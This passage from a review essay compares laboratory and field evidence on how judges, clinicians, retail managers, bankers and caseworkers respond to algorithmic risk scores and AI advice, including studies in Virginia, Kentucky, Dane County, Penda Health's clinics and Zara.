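Experiments with lay people usually ask them to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who will be rearrested, with or without a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such experiments make human and algorithmic predictions comparable but simplify the information a real judge would have. They also tend not to ask participants to decide what should happen to the defendant. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked some of their 2,140 lay participants to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The risk score made these participants react more strongly to differences in perceived risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention.

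Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave a similar task to 340 judges with sentencing experience. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises the experiment, which appeared in *Law and Human Behavior* in 2020. Each judge read about one man convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. The researchers varied whether the man was relatively poor (a casual labourer who had dropped out of high school) or relatively affluent (a computer technician with a degree), and whether the file included a risk assessment. The table gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison.

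| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Averaged over the two defendants, the probability was about 53 per cent with or without the risk assessment. But the assessment reversed which defendant the judges treated more harshly. Skeem and colleagues think that poverty can make an offender seem less to blame, since he had fewer chances in life, but also more likely to offend again. They think the assessment shifted the judges' attention from blame to risk.

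They also give reasons to expect a smaller effect in court. They chose a case where either probation or jail would have been a normal sentence, which leaves the most room for irrelevant influences. The defendant was at medium to high risk, and the results may not hold for low-risk defendants or other offences. Real judges also see fuller files and meet the people involved.

In Virginia's sentencing records, unemployed defendants received sentences about 7 per cent shorter than employed defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023, *Online Appendix*). Judges in the vignette did the opposite when they had a risk assessment. The comparison is rough because unemployment is only one sign of poverty, and the figure doesn't show how the same judges treated unemployed defendants before receiving risk scores.

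### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made its pretrial risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Release without a money bond became the default for defendants whom the tool rated low or moderate risk, though judges could still decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate in this group by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

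The statewide figure combines judges who behaved very differently. The median judge granted release without a money bond to 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70 per cent and others to almost nobody. Releases later fell, so a study ending after six months would have reported a gain that did not last. Judges may have lost interest in the score, but the release rate also depends on who the police arrest and for what.

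From July 2002, Virginia courts calculated a risk score at sentencing for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent record and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. The legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or a shorter term. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the front sheet of the judge's papers had a tick beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

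People just below and just above the cutoff are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences measures its effect. Stevenson and Doleac found that those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and had sentences about 23 per cent shorter. Judges clearly paid attention to the score, although fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Part of the response came from prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions followed guilty pleas, and the score was available during plea negotiations.

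The jump at the cutoff shows only how a tick affects borderline defendants. To measure the effect of the whole system, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the score was introduced. Incarceration among eligible defendants did not fall, apparently because judges became more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards high scorers, and the two changes cancelled out.

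If the score had helped judges to lock up the riskier people, reoffending should still have gone down. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. In their online appendix, they estimate that the rate of new felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When the three years are counted from release, the estimated rise is 1.6 points, which is harder to put down to chance. An earlier policy simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that letting an algorithm decide pretrial detention instead of judges could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without detaining more people. In Virginia, judges still made the decisions and the score only advised them.

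The 2019 working paper also reports that use of the score appeared to decline over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that judges did not find it useful. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), probably still reports this decline, but the evidence for that is indirect. Its abstract does not mention a decline, and its online appendix has no table on use over time. However, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the study for the finding that Virginia judges first used the score and later relied on it less, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute a falling impact to the 2024 version. The decline therefore deserves less confidence than the 6-point jump.

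Judges elsewhere have sometimes ignored the advice from the start. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly disregard a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and argues that individual judges' distrust does not explain this. Studies of bail reform have found mixed results. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describe four before-and-after studies of reforms that included a risk score. Two found that releases without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no change in missed court dates. A third found fewer missed court dates and fewer new crimes. The fourth found only a temporary increase in releases, followed by more missed court dates. Because each reform changed several things at once, none of the studies isolates the effect of the score.

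### A randomised trial with one judge

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomising which cases came with advice. One judge decided at each defendant's first hearing whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. In half of the cases, the judge received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

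The accuracy of a bail decision is hard to measure. A judge can err by releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested if released. Only the first error is visible, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done without it.

Random assignment gets round this. The share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people is either released, which is correct, or given cash bail, which is an error. If the score leads to 10 more correct releases per 1,000 cases, it must therefore also lead to 10 fewer unnecessary bail decisions, even though the researchers can't identify the people concerned. In symbols:

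change in errors = change in (released and rearrested) − change in (released and not rearrested)

Suppose that without the score the judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, of whom 140 are rearrested and 560 are not. With the score the judge releases 720, of whom 150 are rearrested and 570 are not. The judge now makes 10 more errors by releasing people who are rearrested and 10 fewer by detaining people who would not have been, so the score has changed the judge's decisions without making them more accurate.

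Something similar happened in Dane County. With the score, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often (standard error 2.0), but the error rate did not change. Following the score in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, so the final analysis could differ.

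Judges differ greatly in severity, but the trial had one judge decide cases both with and without the score, so differences between judges can't be mistaken for an effect of the advice. The trial is good evidence about this judge. It also shows that giving a judge a validated score is not always enough to improve decisions.

The Dane County study had only one judge, so it can't show how a typical judge would respond or how much judges vary. Its standard error of 2.0 reflects the number of cases, and thousands more cases from the same judge would shrink it without showing how other judges respond. In Kentucky, a study of one judge could have found anything from almost never following the default to following it most of the time, depending on the judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the estimated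 effect would change if the cases were spread over several judges with different exposure to the score. A judge who decides cases both with and without the score may also apply lessons from the first group to the second, which would bias the comparison.

A later trial of the same score shows how much courts can differ. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released 18 per cent of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 24 per cent when they had one. Nearly all of the difference came from cases where the recommendation was release. In those cases, judges chose release 28 per cent of the time when they saw the recommendation and 20 per cent when they did not.

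When judges disagreed with the recommendation, they were usually more lenient than it in Dane County and harsher in Utah. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to convert scores into recommendations, so both the advice and the judges differed between the two.

### Aims the score leaves out

Judges may override a risk score because they misjudge risk, or because they have aims besides preventing reoffending. The clearest evidence for competing aims is how Virginia's judges treated young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it adds many points to a risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they regard young people as less to blame.

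Among defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those of older defendants. Age contributes to the score, so a young person usually has fewer points from other sources than an older person with the same total. Judges might therefore have been responding to a shorter criminal record rather than to age. Holding the guideline sentence constant controls for much of the difference in records, because that sentence depends heavily on the offence and the record.

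Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score still raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published abstract, they describe the judges' departures from the advice as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". They also write that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences.

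Competing aims change what counts as an error. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree with the prediction and still think jail is wrong. A researcher who evaluates decisions only by who reoffends will count the release as a failure to use good advice. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason, and therefore also overestimated the benefit of giving judges better predictions.

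The Dane County measure has the same limitation, because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been rearrested if released, whatever the judge thought of the person's age, family or job. Imai and colleagues propose an approach that also considers what would happen if the judge required cash bail. If someone would commit a new offence with or without cash bail, or only because detention disrupted their life, a high risk score is a poor reason to require it.

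### Sharing the blame

A recommendation can also change a decision without changing anyone's view of the risk, by changing who takes the blame if things go wrong. Judges may face a newspaper campaign if someone they release commits a violent crime, but they will probably never find out if they detain someone harmless. Many of the Virginia judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed described this imbalance. Kentucky's circuit judges must win elections, and Virginia's must be reappointed by the legislature.

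Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, builds a model in which judges weigh the predicted risk against the costs of detention and of misconduct. In a simplified version, a judge releases a defendant when

probability of misconduct × cost to the judge if it happens < cost of detention

Suppose a judge counts detaining a defendant as a loss of 1 and a crime by a released defendant as a loss of 5. The judge then releases anyone whose risk is below 1/5, or 20 per cent. If a recommendation to release shifts a quarter of the blame away from the judge, the loss from a crime falls to 3.75 and the threshold rises to 1/3.75, or about 27 per cent. The judge now releases a defendant with a 25 per cent risk, although the judge's estimate of that risk has not changed.

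The Kentucky reform allowed Albright to test this. Judges already had access to the risk predictions before June 2011, when the reform added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. If advice works only by informing people, the added recommendation should not have changed judges' decisions. Albright compared cases that gained the lenient recommendation with high-risk cases that did not, before and after the change. Lenient bail decisions rose by about 50 per cent among the low- and moderate-risk cases.

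The reform also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may have ignored until then. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The difference in judges' decisions across that boundary before the reform implies that they were already using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

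Another check was limited to people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious, so judges learned nothing from the label. Lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

This is compatible with the 4-point rise in releases from the same reform, because the two figures measure different things. Albright counts decisions not to require money, while the release rate measures how many people got out. If a defendant would have paid the bail anyway, dropping the requirement spares them the expense without adding a release. A percentage increase can also look large when the starting level is low. If 24 decisions in 100 were lenient to begin with, a 50 per cent rise is 12 more decisions in every 100.

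Albright's results show more clearly that recommendations have an effect of their own than why they do. Shared blame would explain the effect, but a Kentucky judge might also have followed the new default because it was in a statute and judges generally try to apply the law, or because departing from a default takes more effort. Albright says only that the results are consistent with reduced liability.

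Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders gives some further support. The state designed it to permit longer sentences for high scorers, and it never recommended leniency. Yet sentences fell on average after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient. This is one of several explanations they consider, and they had relatively few cases.

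If blame matters this much, the same tool should have different effects depending on how judges are chosen. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky and Virginia with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and two successive governors championed criminal justice reform. The comparison covers only three states, and New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time.

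### What a laboratory task could have revealed

Most advice experiments would have missed the competing aims. If participants are paid to predict accurately who will reoffend, one who thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance can express this only by entering a prediction they don't believe. In the data, this would look like placing too little weight on good advice.

Laboratory experiments can detect competing aims if they ask participants to choose a sentence instead of making a prediction. Skeem and colleagues did this and found that judges sometimes treated poverty as an excuse and sometimes as a danger. Green and Chen found competing aims among lay participants too. A vignette with a young defendant would very likely have shown that judges are reluctant to jail the young whatever the score. Researchers could not have used it to predict the 4-point effect in Virginia, which depended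 on how many defendants were young and how many had scores near the cutoff.

Blame is much harder to reproduce, because fictional defendants can't commit crimes and participants can't lose office over their decisions. Researchers could create a mild version by telling half the participants that a panel will question them about released defendants who reoffend, but not about harmless people they detain. They could then show some participants only a prediction and others the same prediction with a recommendation to release. If the recommendation increased releases mainly among people who expected questioning, shared blame would be a good explanation.

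Such an experiment might get the direction of the effect right, but how well it estimated the size would depend on how closely an awkward interview resembles a lost election. The direction could also be wrong. Accountability made Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's participants rely less on faulty automation, but a Kentucky judge who is accountable to voters may follow a lenient recommendation because it offers some protection from blame, or reject it because an opponent can still run an advertisement about the one release that ended badly.

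### Whether judges are wrong to follow the score less

It may have been reasonable for judges to follow Virginia's score less. After a year of using it, they may have learned how weakly it predicted reoffending. The score had an AUC of 0.58, so in a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it ranked the reoffender as riskier only 58 per cent of the time. The tool was not badly built, but future crime among people convicted of similar minor felonies is hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac trained a more flexible model on many more facts about the same defendants and reached only 0.59.

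Judges can also know things the checklist omits, such as signs of remorse or gang tattoos, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge in Dane County did better than the recommendation alone would have, if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in rearrest. At lower values the data do not show which did better, and they do not show the recommendation alone doing better at any value tested.

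Some overrides are still unwise. Among Virginia defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge, Black defendants received sentences about 12 per cent longer, which no accepted aim of sentencing explains. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities grew after its introduction, partly because judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. The Dane County judge did not reliably pick the right recommendations to reject. Elected judges who detain people to protect their own careers are also pursuing a competing aim, but one that few citizens would endorse.

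Judges who rarely follow the advice aren't necessarily using it badly. In Virginia, the strictest judges diverted about 20 per cent of the people the score recommended for diversion, and the most lenient almost 70 per cent. Some of that gap may reflect local shortages of alternatives to jail. If the rest reflects different views about punishment, a more accurate score would do little to close it.

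## How advice fits into work in hospitals, firms and public services

In most advice experiments, the recommendation appears at the same point in every trial and the participant has nothing else to attend to. At work, the organisation decides when advice appears, who sees it and whether staff need approval to reject it. Workload, colleagues and managers also affect what people do with it. Two clinics can therefore use the same software under different conditions, and a laboratory finding may hold in one but not the other.

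### When the advice appears

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried two ways of giving its clinicians advice from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes both. The clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

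In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button in the patient's electronic record to ask for comments. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used the button in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version, AI Consult, automatically checks each part of the record, such as the diagnosis, when the clinician completes it and moves on. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change anything or give a reason.

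Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the advice right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so advice about the prescription came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which for some was a major change in how they worked. Neither problem would have shown up in an experiment, because participants can revise an answer freely until they submit it.

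### What managers do about it

Penda tested the second version of the tool by randomly giving it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 patient visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

For the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to make them act on its alerts. The software ran for the comparison group without showing alerts, so Penda could see how often each group left a serious problem uncorrected. At the start, both groups did so in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, so the alerts were making almost no difference.

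Penda then had experienced colleagues coach the others and managers tell each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the comparison group. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

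| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the second period as evidence that coaching and feedback helped. That is plausible, especially given the change in unresolved alerts, but Penda's engineers also made the software much faster during the first month, and clinicians gained experience with it. The intervals for the two periods overlap, and the effect on the choice of tests did not grow. Still, a study that ended after four weeks would have found no clear benefit for diagnosis or treatment, although one appeared later.

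### Written cases and real patients

The closest laboratory comparison is a trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. All had their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, an earlier language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to +8 points. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

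Doctors gained more in a second trial, in which 92 of them said how they would manage patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

The effect at Penda looks at least as large, though the sizes aren't strictly comparable because one is a percentage of visits with an error and the other is a score on a written case. In the second period, the tool prevented about 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits. Since this was a 16 per cent reduction, the error rate must have fallen from roughly 35 per cent of visits to 29 per cent. The same calculation for treatment errors gives a fall from about 57 to 49 per cent. For diagnosis, the clinics showed a benefit that the laboratory trial did not detect.

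Workflow may explain part of this. The doctors in the trial had to think of something to ask, while Penda's tool interrupted clinical officers when it found a problem. Clinical officers also have much less training than the doctors in the trial, which leaves more errors for the tool to catch. Nobody has given Penda's alerts to American doctors or a blank chat window to clinical officers, so the effects of workflow and training can't yet be separated.

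In the study by Korom and colleagues, the raters looked for errors using only the written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who records a patient's temperature after seeing a pop-up may get a better rating for care that was otherwise the same. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which made the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

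In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial designed mainly to measure the effect on patients' health. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not.

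The estimate changes direction after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The adjusted odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, though the interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. One reason for the change may be that the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. A single large clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients with the tool and 9 per cent of those without. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

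The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The quality of decisions therefore changed in the same direction as in the laboratory, but a benefit to patients remains unproven. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions can prevent only a few bad outcomes.

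This trial added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians left much of its advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28 per cent. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tended to give good advice too little weight, and clinicians seem to do the same in practice.

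### Polyp detection in trials and in routine colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious while the doctor is looking. This timing is close to ideal because the doctor can check the spot immediately.

Cesare Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials of such software, with 18,232 patients, in a 2023 review in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Doctors using the software found at least one adenoma in 44 per cent of patients, compared with 36 per cent without it. A later review by Harsh Patel and colleagues pooled eight non-randomised studies, most closer to routine practice, and found rates of 44 per cent with the software and 38 per cent without it.

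Patel and colleagues estimated that, outside randomised trials, the software raised the chance of finding an adenoma by 11 per cent in relative terms, with an interval from a 3 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise. The trials gave a rise of 24 per cent. The routine data are therefore compatible with both no effect and the full effect from the trials, so they don't establish Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the software was ineffective outside trials.

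Some individual hospitals have had more clearly disappointing results. At Stanford, Uri Ladabaum and colleagues switched the software on with little instruction and let doctors use it as they liked. The doctors found adenomas in about 40 per cent of patients, compared with about 42 per cent before. Over the period they studied, the change was not even in the same direction as in the trial.

The difference may arise because doctors in trials can see whether the software is on and know that someone is counting the adenomas, so they may look more carefully at whatever it marks. In routine use they can glance at a box and move on. Comparisons with an earlier period also assume that nothing else changed, including the patients and the doctors' unaided performance. A test of workflow would need to vary instruction or supervision while keeping the software constant, and none of these studies did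 so.

### Workload and old habits at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara began using software to set prices for its clearance sales in 2008. Each week the software forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, and one manager per country made the final decision. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that a pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without any pressure.

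Managers often didn't accept the prices that software recommended for Zara's winter sales in 2010. They accepted 61 per cent of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 per cent where a franchise ran them. Competing aims, which explain much of what judges do, are a less likely cause here because the software and their bonus promoted the same goal.

The managers were mostly still applying their rule of thumb from before the software arrived, which was to cut a product's price if it seemed unlikely to sell out before the sales ended. But selling everything doesn't always earn the most. If 100 shirts remain and a shop can sell 80 at €20 or all 100 at €15, the higher price brings in €1,600 and the lower one €1,500. The software's median recommendation was no price cut, while the managers' median cut was about 20 per cent. The probability that a manager rejected the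 recommendation rose by about 1 percentage point for each extra week a product would take to sell out.

Few laboratory participants start with their own rule for pricing shirts. Newcomers have no old method to defend, so experiments with them could well overestimate how readily experienced staff will adopt pricing software.

Workload had opposite effects in the two groups of countries. Laboratory experiments by Clare Snyder and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an algorithm when they are busier. Franchise managers did so slightly. With each additional price to set within a product group, their probability of rejecting a recommendation fell by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 54 per cent. Managers of Zara's own stores relied on the recommendations less when busier, and their probability of rejecting one rose by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 39 per cent.

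Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that working alongside colleagues explains the difference between own-store and franchise managers. The own-store managers all worked at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where they could compare themselves with one another, and they may have wanted to prove their worth when the job got harder. Franchise managers worked separately. This explanation is a guess, because the data contain prices but not motives, and the two groups also differed in other ways.

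Zara later changed the software's display twice. In summer 2011 it began showing managers their revenue relative to the original value of the stock. This had no clear effect on how often they followed the advice. A year later it added the same figure from the previous year's sales, and franchise managers' acceptance of the advice rose by about 9.5 points relative to that of own-store managers. The figure seems to have been of little use to managers until they had something to compare it with.

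That estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial, because Zara changed the display for everyone at once. Acceptance rose most among franchise managers who had previously accepted the fewest recommendations and fell among those who had accepted the most. Part of this pattern would appear even if the new display had done nothing, since unusually low and high rates tend to move back towards the average. Revenue and acceptance both improved between 2010 and 2013, but the comparison can't show how much of the revenue improvement came from the software.

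### The effort of dealing with advice

Advice meant to reduce a person's work can add to it. Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three hospital departments whose AI tools gave results without showing how they had reached them. A radiologist who disagreed with the tool had to work out whether it had detected something real. According to the summary in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in two of the three departments found this so demanding that they stopped taking the AI into account.

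The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, did move towards the AI's prediction, though too little. Participants in an experiment have to answer with the prediction on the screen, and they have set aside time to do so. Radiologists with a queue of patients can save time by ignoring the tool. Three departments are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that average reliance in an experiment can miss people who would stop using the system.

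Wolczynski and colleagues tested one remedy in an online experiment on personal finance decisions. Some participants received advice on every decision. Others used an AI that told them it would advise only on some decisions. The researchers chose these at random, so the advice was no better than in the first group. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when it came less often, apparently because this lightened their mental burden. The selective AI tended to reduce acceptance among people who thought they knew little.

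An organisation could therefore get more use out of the same model by giving confident staff less of its advice. It is less certain that this would have kept the radiologists engaged, because the participants rated their own expertise and risked little by being wrong, and a hospital could not withhold warnings at random.

### Advice that reaches customers through a banker

In many services, the person who uses the AI doesn't make the final decision. A bank adviser may consult a model and then recommend an investment, which the customer can accept or refuse. The model's advice is then followed only if both the adviser and the customer accept it.

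Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied both steps at a large German savings bank. They trained a model to predict whether personal loans would default, and it was right about 73 per cent of the time. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and again after seeing the model's estimate of the risk. The researchers withheld the model's recommendation on whether to invest so the bankers had to think about what the risk implied. Each banker could earn up to €20 for correct recommendations.

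After seeing the estimate, bankers made the same recommendation as the model in 70 per cent of cases. Their accuracy was 3 points lower than the model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But the study included only 27 bankers, so the result is also compatible with a loss of about 8 points. It is about as consistent with no loss as with the laboratory average, in which people with AI do somewhat worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

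The second step was a randomised experiment with 130 customers visiting two branches. Each received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and a lottery determined which customers would be paid according to one of their decisions. Customers decided first alone and then again after advice. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the banker's advice without hearing about the AI.

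For four of the loans, the AI and the bankers had given identical advice, so only the label differed. Customers' final decisions matched the advice 79 per cent of the time when it came from a banker with an AI, and 68 per cent when it came from an AI alone. The gap remained when Yang and colleagues analysed all ten loans and allowed for differences in the advice, and it was larger for riskier loans.

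Customers followed the banker just as much when nobody mentioned the AI, so they did not seem to think that a banker and an AI together gave better advice. An online experiment that gave everyone identical advice suggested that emotional trust was the explanation, because people felt more comfortable with a recommendation when a human was involved. The effect was in the same direction online and among real customers at a bank.

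The experiment is a framed field experiment in List's terms, since customers knew they were taking part in a study and invested money the researchers had given them. They might be more cautious with their own savings. Following the advice more closely also paid off because seven of the ten recommendations in each version were correct. A banker's reassurance would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

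The bankers also saw only the seven facts about each loan that the model was given, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, so they had no extra information to contribute. A banker who had met the borrower might have had some.

### When workers know more than the model

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has used public records to score the risk to the children in each case. For a time, a technical fault made it show some workers the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this rare opportunity to study bad advice in a real workplace in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

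The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when the score was high and rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. The approval rule made overriding a score more work and could have led workers to accept bad advice, but in many cases they still rejected it.

The call workers handled faulty advice much better than the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study, who answered film trivia with a faulty AI. This is probably mainly because the workers had more information. A call worker has heard the caller's account and can look up the family's history, while someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform has little to check the AI's answer against. Automation bias is still possible in child welfare, since workers did follow some of the wrong scores, but the field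 result suggests that experiments exaggerate it when they give participants no other information to use.

General distrust of the tool is a weaker explanation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in which the county's workers said they had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They made a shared game of learning about it. But distrust alone would make people reject correct scores as often as wrong ones, and the workers could tell them apart to some extent. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from what the tool should have shown, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

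Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a company that sells replacement car parts, where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. They report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent, which agrees in direction with the negative synergy in laboratory studies. But overrides raised profitability for new products whose sales were still growing. A new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, and a merchant may have heard from garages that they will soon need it.

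The average loss therefore depends on the mix of products, much as the effect of advice in a clinic depends on its mix of patients. A company could keep most of the benefit of merchants' knowledge by letting them override the tool only for new products.

An organisation could also change the point at which people intervene. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele tested this with 24 merchants and 17,476 products at a spare-parts chain. When merchants could adjust the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than when the algorithm ran without human intervention.

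Suppose a merchant learns that a new garage will soon need a certain brake pad. If the merchant changes the forecast from 10 pads to 15, the algorithm still works out how many to stock, given the profit on each pad and the cost of keeping unsold ones. A merchant who overrides the final order has to make that calculation too, and may get it wrong even if the news about the garage is right. This could explain why the two experiments had opposite results. But they were separate studies of different decisions, and only an experiment that randomly assigned merchants to adjust either the forecast or the order could settle whether this explanation is correct.

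In the 2025 experiment, more accurate forecasts did not necessarily mean higher profits. The same error can be expensive on a profitable part but costs the company almost nothing on one that sells rarely and earns little. A laboratory study that scored merchants on forecast accuracy could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about whether their adjustments were worthwhile.

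## How reliance changes with repeated exposure

Some field results changed during the studies. At Penda, the alerts prevented more errors after the first month than during it, while judges in Virginia apparently came to rely less on the risk score. A single-session experiment would have missed both changes because it measures only how people respond to advice that is new to them.

### Four effects of advice over time

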